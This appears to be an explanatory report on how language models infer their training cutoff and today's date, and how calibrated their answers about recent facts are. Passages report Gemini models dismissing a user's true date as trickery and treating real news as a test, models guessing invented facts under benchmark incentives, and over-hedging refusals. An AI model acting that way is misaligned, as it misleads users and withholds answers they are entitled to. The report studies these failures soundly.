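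The tense a model uses for a year seems to come from simple counts in its training text. Ai2 trained the OLMo2 models first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, better one. Van Adrichem and colleagues took a sample from each stage and counted how often each year appeared in a sentence with each tense. These counts put the present in 2017 for the first stage and 2023 for the second. Counting only the exact phrase gave 2020 and 2024. The year the models themselves took as the present moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024, so the smaller second stage was enough to move it forward by two years.

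In OLMo2-7B, a very small part of the model's activity controls the tense. The researchers ran the model on two phrases with different years and copied the activity along a single direction from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the tense in the second run to fit the year in the first. Copying along a random direction produced the expected tense 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both years needed the same tense. In some early layers, copying also worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789", so the model seems to attach a tense to almost anything that looks like a year.

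Naming a future event instead of a year doesn't make a model use the future tense. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo2 models still favoured the past tense, although their training data ended in 2023 and those games took place in 2026. When asked about the latest holders of titles and offices, the base models gave the current answer for only 4% of prompts and an outdated one for 81%. A model can therefore use the right tense for 2023 but give answers about title holders that are several years out of date.

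### Why the tense estimate should come early

This test should be biased toward the future tense, because much of the text about a year is written after it ends. People write "In 2022 there will be" before or during 2022, so a collection made at the end of 2023 can include all of that text. But it will lack much of the text containing "In 2022 there was", because people write most of that after 2022 and are still writing it when the collection is made.

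Suppose people write 100 sentences about any given year in the present or future tense, all before the year ends. They also write 20 in the past tense before the year ends, 60 in each of the next two years, and 80 later. At the end of 2023, the collection has these sentences:

| Year | "Is", "are" or "will" | "Was" or "were" | Past tense, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 140 | 220 |
| 2022 | 100 | 80 | 220 |
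| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 220 |

The year 2022 is the first in which the present and future tenses outweigh the past tense, so the test puts the present a year before the cutoff. If the collection had all 220 past-tense sentences about 2022, that year would count as past.

In general, if people eventually write W past-tense sentences about a year and P in the other tenses, the year starts to count as past when

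W × F(a) > P

where F(a) is the completeness of the past-tense text. In the example, F has to exceed 100 / 220, or about 45%. The slower the past-tense text arrives, the earlier the estimate falls.

By year, eight of the 13 models come out early, four exact and one late, so the results lean in the expected direction. However, the link to truncation is an inference that van Adrichem and colleagues neither made nor tested. The results are also weaker evidence for it than they look, because the 13 models amount to about six independent cases. The three Llama models gave identical dates and probably share much of their training text, and the Pythia, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J models were all trained on versions of the Pile.

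Rounding to whole years explains some of the early estimates. OLMo-7B's training data ended in February or March 2023, so it contains very little text from 2023, and an estimate of 2022 is hardly a mistake. In the monthly version, the model's estimate was only a month or two early.

The yearly and monthly versions also disagree by more than truncation can easily explain. The yearly version puts RedPajama's present in 2021 and GPT-J's in 2019, while the monthly version puts them in January 2023 and November 2020. Perhaps forecasts tend to name a year ("In 2030 there will be") while reports of recent events name a month, which would make the yearly estimates too early even if the text were complete. Excluding OLMo2-7B, the monthly estimates are only about three months early on average. The monthly version also has problems, because people rarely write "In 2023 April there".

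Repeated crawling of old pages is another possible cause. Each new copy of a 2021 page that looks ahead to 2022 adds to the future-tense count, even if no later text is missing. For Llama, the stated cutoff of December 2023 may also be later than most of the data. *LLMLagBench*, which tests knowledge of news events, put the last drop for Llama 3.1 8B in March 2023, a month before the date estimated from tense.

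A developer with dated text could separate these causes by counting the past-tense sentences about 2022 written in each later month. If truncation is responsible, adding text from the next two years, with repeated pages removed, should make the model clearly treat 2022 as past.

### How a model learns to state a year

Asking a base model what year it is works badly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is", and averaged the answers. Near the end of OLMo2-1B's initial training, its answers averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts, and it assigned them only about 6% probability. Yet its verb tenses already implied that the present was 2023.

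That changed when Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example requests and answers, the first step of post-training. All ten prompts then produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%. The most common year in the fine-tuning examples was also 2023, while in the earlier training text it had been 2008 and then 2010.

The model could have learned the date from the examples, or it could have learned from them how to answer a direct question using what it already knew. To find out which, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning themselves with altered examples.

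Removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more left 76% of the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on this subset consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19%. A control model fine-tuned on all the data answered 2023, with a probability of 48%. So practice at following instructions was enough to make the answers consistent, but the model also needed the years in the examples to reach 2023.

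They then trained eight models on examples in which every year was shifted by a fixed amount, between 35 years back and 200 years forward. Seven models output the shifted year exactly, and the eighth was off by one year. A model whose examples were shifted forward 200 years output 2223.

The tense matched the shifted year in only one of the eight models. Three came within three years of their targets (2017, 2029 and 2041), but with a target of 2223, the tense still implied 2022. A few fine-tuning examples apparently can't override what a model has learned from trillions of words about which years to describe in the past tense.

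The year a model states therefore depends more on its fine-tuning examples than on when its training data ends.

### What a date in the prompt changes

The easiest way to tell a model the date is to put it in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo2-1B the instruction "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model stated the right year in 50.7% of cases. After fine-tuning with a date in the system prompt, it did so in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of less than half a year.

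The year at which the model switched from "was" to "is" or "will" matched the year given in the prompt for only six of 351 years (1.7%). The switch always fell between 2019 and 2030, so these matches may just be cases where the prompt's year was close to where the model would have switched anyway. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, for example, the model stated 2041 but switched tense at 2024.

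Among nine models tested from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, larger ones did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time but used the tense that fit that year for only 1.1% of targets. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest score for tense, at 53.3%, while Gemma 3 27B scored 26%.

Even editing the model's weights directly changed only the year it stated or the year its verb tense implied, not both. An edit aimed at the stated year left the year implied by tense between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023.

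Putting the date in the prompt is still worthwhile, because for most users it matters more that the model states the right date and uses it in calculations. But a developer shouldn't take a correct answer to "What year is it?" as evidence that the rest of the model's output will fit that year.

### From the training data to the day of use

A model that used its training cutoff as today's date would be wrong even if it had estimated the cutoff perfectly. It has to add the months between the cutoff and its release, and then the months since release.

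The gap between a model's cutoff and its release varies. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a developer who worked on Google's Gemini software put it at six to twelve months, because preparing data, training and testing all take time. Anthropic has recently been faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, a little over four months later. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, about two months later.

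The second gap can be much longer. In September 2026, Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 as a current model, though its reliable cutoff was February 2025, a year and a half earlier.

We can use Fable 5 to work out what date a model should guess when its prompt doesn't give one. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. If people use it evenly over that first year, the average day of use is about 9 December 2026, ten months after the end of January, and about 44% of the use falls in 2027. So the model should guess late 2026 and treat 2027 as nearly as likely as 2026. It should not guess January 2026, because Anthropic did not release it until June.

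Many products avoid this guesswork by giving the model the current date. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that Claude's website and apps use a system prompt to supply the date at the start of every conversation, but that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other developers use to run Claude in their own software. Those developers need to supply the date themselves.

Anthropic's prompts also give the cutoff, sometimes more precisely than its product tables do. Opus 4.7's prompt gives the end of January 2026, and Sonnet 4.6's gives the beginning of August 2025, whereas a table that lists only "August 2025" leaves the date uncertain by nearly a month. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes Fable 5.1's prompt, which includes an instruction to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking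 to someone from today. This wording is sensible because it keeps the date of the knowledge separate from the date of the conversation.

A prompt can also tell a model about recent events. Willison quotes a part of Opus 5's prompt that describes events after the model's training data cutoff, including a suspension, and adds that Claude knows about them only from that notice. But a developer can cover only a few events this way.

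### Models that reject the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 and posted that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025". According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet access at first and accused him of trickery. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

An earlier version, Gemini 2.5, had a similar problem. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the model had dismissed dates in 2025 as "likely just a system clock issue". When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite a post by Willison about Google's image model Nano Banana, which treated December 2024 as the future despite a documented cutoff of June 2025.

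A model may treat the present as hypothetical even when it has search results or a date in the prompt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post about Gemini 3 Pro, reproduces some of the model's reasoning before it answered questions in February 2026. The model had real news articles from that year but treated them as signs of an "alternate reality or satire". In another case, it treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but it spent a lot of its reasoning on elaborate hypothetical scenarios.

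These are anecdotes, all about Google's models, and none of them shows how often the problem occurs. The gap between tense and stated year may be the cause, since the model had the date and still treated the year as the future, but other causes are plausible too. Developers often test models on invented scenarios, and they train them to distrust suspicious text because attackers can hide instructions in web pages. A reader of the blog post suggested that such training might lead a model to mistake real but surprising news for a trick.

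Whatever the cause, teaching a model that a long time has probably passed since its training should help. Another reader proposed telling Gemini that search results will surprise it as much as they would someone who had spent months in a cave.

### Asking a model to forget

Researchers sometimes want a model to treat an earlier date as the present. For example, they may want to test its forecasts of past elections against the actual results, without the model knowing those results. The easiest method is to instruct the model to answer as if its knowledge ended before the vote.

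Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, used three sets of questions to test instructions that tell a model to pretend its cutoff is earlier. The instructions worked reasonably well when a question asked directly about something after the pretended cutoff. They often failed when the later event affected the answer but wasn't what the question asked about. For instance, a model that knows about the pandemic will probably predict losses when asked about airline profits in 2020, even if the question doesn't mention the pandemic.

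In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction. They had the model restate its pretended cutoff in one sentence, then list relevant facts with their dates, and then answer. The table shows how often three models chose the right answer to the questions about causes.

| Model | Plain instruction | With "think step by step" | With both recall steps |
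|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 61% | 70% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up later events, which then shape the answer. The recall steps helped all three models, but the best still got 30% of the answers wrong.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had occurred, with the pretended cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. With both recall steps, the rate was 89% to 91% at every distance. These high scores are less impressive because the right answer was always "No", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

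*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) concludes that forecasting tests should not rely on such instructions, because a model can keep using what it knows about the outcome without mentioning it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found the same problem with monthly financial facts. When models had to answer as of a past date, they stopped claiming to know later facts but could still answer questions about them.

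The models in that test also claimed no knowledge of facts after the date they believed to be their cutoff, but they correctly answered many questions about facts they had said they didn't know. The test covers only one economy and three kinds of financial facts, and a model can sometimes get such a fact right by continuing a trend. Still, the test suggests that a model that places its own cutoff too early may withhold knowledge it has.

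### Correcting a model's own guess

If a model underestimates its cutoff because its training text contains little about the last months, the delay distribution can in principle correct the estimate. In the earlier chain-ladder example, coverage was 50% complete after one quarter, 75% after two, 90% after three and 100% after four. Suppose the same shares apply to a model whose training text ends on 31 December 2025, and the model treats any quarter with less than 80% of its eventual coverage as falling after its cutoff.

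| Quarter of 2025 | Completeness | The model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 100% | before the cutoff |
| April to June | 90% | before the cutoff |
| July to September | 75% | after the cutoff |
| October to December | 50% | after the cutoff |

The model's estimate of its cutoff is the end of June, which is two quarters too early. Adding back the number of quarters below the threshold corrects the estimate to the end of December. By coincidence, the two cutoffs that Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4.5 are also two quarters apart.

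The size of the correction depends on the completeness threshold. At 70%, only the last quarter falls short, so the correction is one quarter. At 95%, it is three quarters. Nobody has shown that models apply such a threshold, and a model can't directly measure how complete its text for a quarter is, because there may be little text when little happened.

Instead of using the threshold, a developer could measure the error on earlier models. If three previous models each put their cutoff about six months too early, it would be reasonable to add six months to the next one's guess. But the errors would have to be consistent, and so far they aren't. In the *LLMLagBench* comparison, the declared cutoff was 34 months later than the model's own answer for GPT-OSS-120B, nine months later for Claude Sonnet 4, and the same for Llama. Adding six months to Llama's answer would make a correct date wrong.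 The correction only makes sense when the model's guess comes from how much it remembers about each period, not when it learned the date in fine-tuning.

When a model estimates today's date, the correction for thin coverage may also be smaller than the correction for the time since its training text ended. Suppose the developer releases the model in the example six months after the end of its training text, and people use it evenly for a year. The average day of use is then at the end of December 2026. A model that took its first guess, June 2025, as the present would be 18 months behind. Thin coverage accounts for six of those months, and the time to release and the time in service account for the other twelve. A developer can remove the whole error by putting the date in the prompt.

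## Calibrated statements about recent facts

A model given the current date in its prompt still needs an estimate of how reliable its recall is. Users' questions about recent facts ask either whether something happened or whether something is still true. For both, we can use estimates of recall and of the cutoff to calculate a probability that a good answer should reflect.

### Did it happen?

Suppose a user asks whether dockworkers at a certain port went on strike in a particular month. Strikes at that port are fairly common during pay talks, so the probability before consulting memory is 0.3. The model has no memory of a strike. If r is the probability that the model would recall a strike that did happen, Bayes' rule gives

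P(strike | no memory) = 0.3 × (1 − r) / (0.3 × (1 − r) + 0.7)

The 0.7 is the probability that there was no strike, in which case there is nothing to remember.

If the month was long before the training text ends, r might be 0.95. The probability of a strike is then 0.015 / 0.715 = 0.02, and the model can answer no. If it was the last month before the cutoff, r might be 0.4, and the probability falls only to 0.18 / 0.88 = 0.20. A model that answered no as confidently in the second case as in the first would understate the chance of a strike by a factor of ten. If the month came after the training text ends, r is 0 and the probability stays at 0.3.

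How much the model can infer from having no memory of an event also depends on the event's size. The table uses the invented recall curve from earlier for an event that eventually gets 400 documents.

| Age of the event when the text ends | Chance of recall | Probability that it happened, given no memory |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 81% | 8% |
| 12 months | 67% | 12% |
| 6 months | 46% | 19% |
| 3 months | 21% | 25% |
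| 1 month | 2% | 30% |

For an event with 4,000 documents, recall is over 99% at every age in the table, so the probability is below 1%. A model can therefore confidently rule out an earthquake that destroyed a capital city in the last month of its training text, but it should give much less confident answers about a strike at one port.

The user's wording also affects the prior. Somebody who asks why the strike ended has probably heard of one, which might raise the prior to 0.8. If r is 0.4, the probability that there was a strike is still 0.71 after the model finds no memory of one, so the model should not tell the user that there was no strike.

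Having a memory of the strike is much stronger evidence than having none. If the model "remembers" a strike in 2% of cases where none happened, a memory raises the probability of a strike from 0.3 to 0.95 when r is 0.95, and to 0.90 when r is only 0.4. But false memories may be more common for the last few weeks. If the union announced a strike and called it off at the last minute, the training text might include only the announcement. With a false memory rate of 10% and r at 0.4, a memory raises the probability only to 0.63.

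### Is it still so?

Suppose a minister has a 2% chance of leaving office each month, so ministers in that post last about four years on average. If she held the post in a given month, the probability that she still holds it n months later is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.78 after 12 months and 0.70 after 18. Eighteen months after its cutoff, a model that places the cutoff six months too late will therefore give 0.78 instead of 0.70. A model that assumes today's date is its cutoff date will give 1.

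The thinly covered months before the cutoff fall in between. Suppose the model's knowledge is dependable until 18 months ago, its training text ends 12 months ago, and it would recall a change of minister in the six months between with probability 0.4. The probability is 0.695 that no change happened, 0.069 that a change happened in those six months and the model missed it, and 0.191 that the first change came after the text ends. If the model recalls no change, the probability that she is still minister is therefore 0.695 / (0.695 + 0.069 + 0.191) = 0.73.

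Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested nearly the same formula on real posts. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as who coaches a team or heads a government, and estimated the probability that each had changed since a model's cutoff as

1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. For our minister, ρ is about 0.24, which gives 0.22 after a year, or 1 − 0.78.

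Among facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula ranked a fact that had changed again since the cutoff above one that had not 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The formula could not rank facts with no earlier changes, because ρ was zero for all of them. For those facts, a developer could use the average rate for similar posts instead.

A constant rate is also a poor fit for some posts. An American president is very unlikely to leave office in any given month, except in the January after an election. If a scheduled election falls between the cutoff and today, the model should base its estimate on the election instead of an average rate.

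A model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for such a formula. Elbadry and colleagues tried eleven other measures, including how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words and whether repeated answers agree. The measures averaged between 49% and 56% on the same kind of ranking, about as good as guessing. This is probably because the old answer was correct throughout the training text, so the model gives it confidently and consistently.

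### Measuring calibration by the age of the event

A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A single figure for all questions can hide a large error about recent events. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It gets 765 of 900 questions about older events right (85%), but only 35 of 100 about the three months before its cutoff. Overall, it is right on 800 of the 1,000, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

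To find the error, a tester has to group the questions by how many months before the training data cutoff each event happened, then compare the model's average confidence with its accuracy in each group. With 100 questions in a group and accuracy of 35%, the margin of error is about 9 points, so testing each of the last 12 months takes well over a thousand questions.

A scoring rule measures the error as a single number. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right. On the 100 recent questions, stating 80% gives a score of 0.43. Stating 35% would give 0.23, even though the model would know no more.

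A test that asks whether events happened needs to include plausible events that did not happen, such as strikes that a union called off and bills that a parliament rejected. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by always answering yes. The false events should be as recent as the true ones, or the model could tell them apart by date.

The tester should count wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions about the last month. The first gets 40 right and 50 wrong, and refuses 10. The second gets 35 right and 10 wrong, and refuses 55. The first has higher accuracy, but most users would be better off with the second. As with cutoff tests, refusals can hide knowledge, so it helps to ask for a best guess and a probability even when the model would normally decline.

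### Why models guess

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right will score better on average by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models still invent facts after post-training. Nine of the ten widely used tests it reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

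They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. The same model should then answer some questions at one target and decline them at the other, so a tester can check its calibration from its behaviour without asking for a probability.

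Kalai and colleagues also link errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect a model to invent at least 20% of birthdays before post-training. The reasoning is based on Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much is missing from the sample.

A developer could count such facts separately for each month of events. A rising share in the last months would suggest that the model will invent more about those months. But the estimate treats the training text as a random sample from a fixed source, so it can't account for a court ruling that nobody had written about by the snapshot date. The developer would still need the delay distribution.

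### Accuracy and abstention on current tests

One test that does penalise wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident. With c right answers, p partly right, i wrong and a declined, they report three figures:

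- accuracy: c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate: i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right
- index: 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

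Models have since learned much more, but they have not improved as much at declining to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, covered the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported that the model ranked first in accuracy but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gives it 65% accuracy and an index of 43. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which is over 60% of those it didn't get right.

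Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads with 79% accuracy and an index of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. That works out to 12% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

These figures are little help in judging how models handle recent facts, because fewer than 2% of the original questions were about information that first became public in 2025, and Artificial Analysis does not report results by the age of the information. A hallucination rate that seems tolerable overall could cause many more errors near the cutoff. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered 20% of questions about the last month before its cutoff and its hallucination rate stayed the same, it would answer 46% of those questions wrongly.

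### What models claim to know near the cutoff

Nobody seems to have published a full test of stated confidence by month before the cutoff. The closest is *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, which uses 2,226 monthly financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation in a given month or a company's closing share price. In one version of each question, the model picks one of several values. In another, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

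To prevent easy guesses, the researchers measured accuracy only on numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would be wrong, and on interest-rate decisions, with rises, cuts and no change weighted equally. Guessing then gives about 27%. The table shows each model's accuracy on these facts and how often it claimed to know the value across the full set.

| Model | Answered correctly | Claimed to know |
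|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% |

GPT-5's accuracy and its claims to know the values both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. It denied knowing any of the later values. But it also denied knowing 46% of the earlier ones, and got 75% of those right.

That isn't necessarily bad calibration. The question sets no confidence target, so a model could reasonably say it doesn't know a value if it is only 75% sure. Picking a share price from four options is also easier than recalling it, so somebody who recognises 55.51 as Intel's closing price for January 2021 might honestly say they didn't know it.

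Llama 3.3 has a more harmful problem. Its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing for events after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses indicated knowledge of events until early 2023, seven quarters later. A user who relied on those responses would get confident answers that were about as accurate as guesses. The length of the gap depends somewhat on the threshold the researchers use to define where knowledge ends. With a different threshold, Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

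### Instructions about recent facts

The easiest way to change how a model talks about recent facts is to give it instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes the general guideline "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is more specific. It instructs that when asked about current office holders, Claude gives its latest information, "notes it may be outdated, and points to web search". Under the same instructions, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after its cutoff that it can't check, and mentions the cutoff only when relevant.

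These are sensible rules for events after the cutoff. But the prompt gives one date, the end of June 2026, and doesn't distinguish June from the previous January. In our strike example, a model should be almost as reluctant to deny a strike in June as one in July. Anthropic warns users in *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* that a model's knowledge is thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". It could add a similar warning with a date to the prompt, for example that having no memory of a smaller event after February is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

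A model may need to be reminded even of a fact from before its reliable cutoff. Willison notes that Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and took office in January 2025. The inauguration was four months before the model's stated reliable cutoff. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny this, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs a year past the inauguration.

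A fact in the prompt can also go out of date. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic tells Opus 5 about the suspension of two other models, warns that things may have changed since, and tells it to check for newer information when it can search.

Instructions may change a model's claims about its knowledge without changing the knowledge it uses, as the experiments with pretended cutoffs showed. In the financial test, GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1% when it was told to answer as of a past date, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The same instruction made such claims more common with DeepSeek-V3.2.

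Models in those experiments have to ignore what they know, which is probably harder than adding a caveat. Still, a developer who adds a warning about months with little training data should check that the model becomes less confident about the right events, because it might just add the same caveat to everything.

### Training on the age of the event

A developer could also train a model to state confidence that depends on an event's age and prominence. By the time a model reaches post-training, people have written more about the last months before its cutoff, so the developer can write questions with known answers about those months. The developer can ask the model each question many times and use the share of correct answers as the target confidence. The model needs information about how recent and prominent each event is, or it can learn only one average level of caution.

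In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used targets of this kind for trivia and mathematics rather than recent news. They estimated what two small models knew by checking repeated answers against the truth and, separately, by measuring how much the answers agreed with one another. The first method worked better. The difference would probably be larger for outdated facts, because a model that names the former minister ten times out of ten would score perfectly on agreement despite being wrong.

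If the developer trains the model on the right answers too, the model may learn those facts and then be more confident about other recent events it has not learned. It is safer to train on one set of events and test on another. For a question about whether something happened, the target should be the Bayesian probability, so the developer needs both events that happened and events that did not, in realistic proportions.

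### Estimates from internal states

A model's internal activity while it processes a question may be a better guide to what it knows than its answer. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models only a name, such as Napoleon, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the resulting activity. The probe's predictions of how many questions about each subject a model would answer correctly correlated with the actual results at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with at most 0.32 for predictions from Wikipedia page views. A probe like this could help estimate r for the strike, but it measures knowledge of the whole subject. It could give a port a high score because the model knows the port's history, even if the training data contained nothing about the last month.

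Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. On facts left out of its training, the probe ranked changed facts above unchanged ones 80% to 93% of the time in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, so that the year in the question would not reveal the answer.

A model's weights can't contain a change that happened after its training, so the probe presumably detects something correlated with change, such as how long the person named had already been in office. It detects more than how often the post changes hands, since on facts with earlier changes it scored 91%, compared with 71% for the formula based on past changes.

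The probe is less accurate for facts with fewer dated mentions. It scored 95% on the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in one large training collection and 78% on the quarter with the fewest. To train the probe, a developer also needs examples of facts that have changed since the model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues had two to three and a half years of changes for their models, but a developer releasing a model two months after its cutoff would have very few. The developer might be able to start from a probe for an older model, though nobody has shown that this works.

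### When to search

A model still needs to estimate the chance that the minister has left, even though a web search could answer the question. Searching takes time and money, some products don't offer it, and the model has to decide when to use it.

Xu and colleagues score a model's overall performance as its accuracy minus α times the share of questions on which it uses a tool. They set α, the penalty for each use, at 0.4 for a search engine. If a searched answer is right 95% of the time, searching scores 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 on average, so the model should search only if its own answer has less than a 55% chance of being right. Both probabilities for the minister, 0.78 and 0.70, are above that threshold, so the model would answer from memory in either case.

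This changes if each wrong answer loses a point, as in AA-Omniscience. Searching is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.4 = 0.50. Answering from memory is worth 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 if the fact is 12 months old, but 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if it is 18 months old. The model should answer from memory in the first case and search in the second, so a six-month error about its cutoff leads to the wrong decision.

Training with such a rule can save many searches. Xu and colleagues cut tool use by nearly half compared with always using the tool, with similar accuracy. For facts that change, Elbadry and colleagues simulated letting a model look up only 20% of questions, assuming that every lookup returned the right answer. Choosing the questions with the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The formula is therefore a reasonable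 choice for a developer who can't read a model's internal states.

Real searches often return old pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about outdated search results that override a model's correct answer. This is more likely when the model misjudges its training cutoff. Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2026 and includes reports that a new minister took office in May. A search returns a page from February 2026 that names her predecessor. The model should still give the new minister's name. But if it estimates its cutoff as December 2025, the page will seem newer than all of its training text, and it may name the predecessor instead.

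So the model has to compare the date of the page with the date of its own information, although page dates are often unreliable.

An empty search result is also weak evidence that a very recent event didn't happen, because people may not have written about it yet. If a search would find 60% of such strikes within a day, finding nothing lowers the probability of a strike yesterday from 0.30 to 0.15. Kalai and colleagues add that search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search fails and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", the model can still expect a higher score from making up an answer.

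### Hedging too much

The opposite risk is that a model hedges every recent fact and becomes useless, and some scores encourage this. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index of zero would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results. On the later leaderboard with Fable 5, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined almost every question.

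GPT-5 denied knowing about 510 of the financial facts from before its knowledge dropped, but chose the right value for about 380 of them. If it had refused all 510, users would have lost 380 right answers and avoided 130 wrong ones. Refusing would be the wrong choice at a confidence target of 50%, but the right one at 90%, where each wrong answer loses 9 points. A developer therefore has to decide how serious errors are before it can say whether a model hedges too much.

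A calibrated answer often needs no hedge. If a model sees a 2% chance that a strike happened two years before its cutoff, it can answer "no" in ordinary conversation. When a caveat is useful, one specific sentence is usually enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in being "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday, so words such as "probably" will often do.

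Suppose a user asks whether Anna Berg, an invented name, is still transport minister. The model's training text ended a year ago and thinly covers the six months before that, so the probability that she still holds the post is 0.73, as calculated above. A good answer would be: "She was minister in the latest information I have, which is more than a year old. She probably still is, but you may want to check the ministry's website before you write to her." Answering "Yes, she is the transport minister" would be worse because it presents old information as current. "I can't provide information about current office holders" would also be worse, because it leaves out a name that is probably right.

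If a user asks whether there was a strike in the last month before the cutoff, "No, there was no strike" is too confident. The model could answer, "I don't recall one, so probably not, but my information about that month is thin and I could easily have missed a short strike." If the user asked about the same month two years earlier, a plain "no" would be better.
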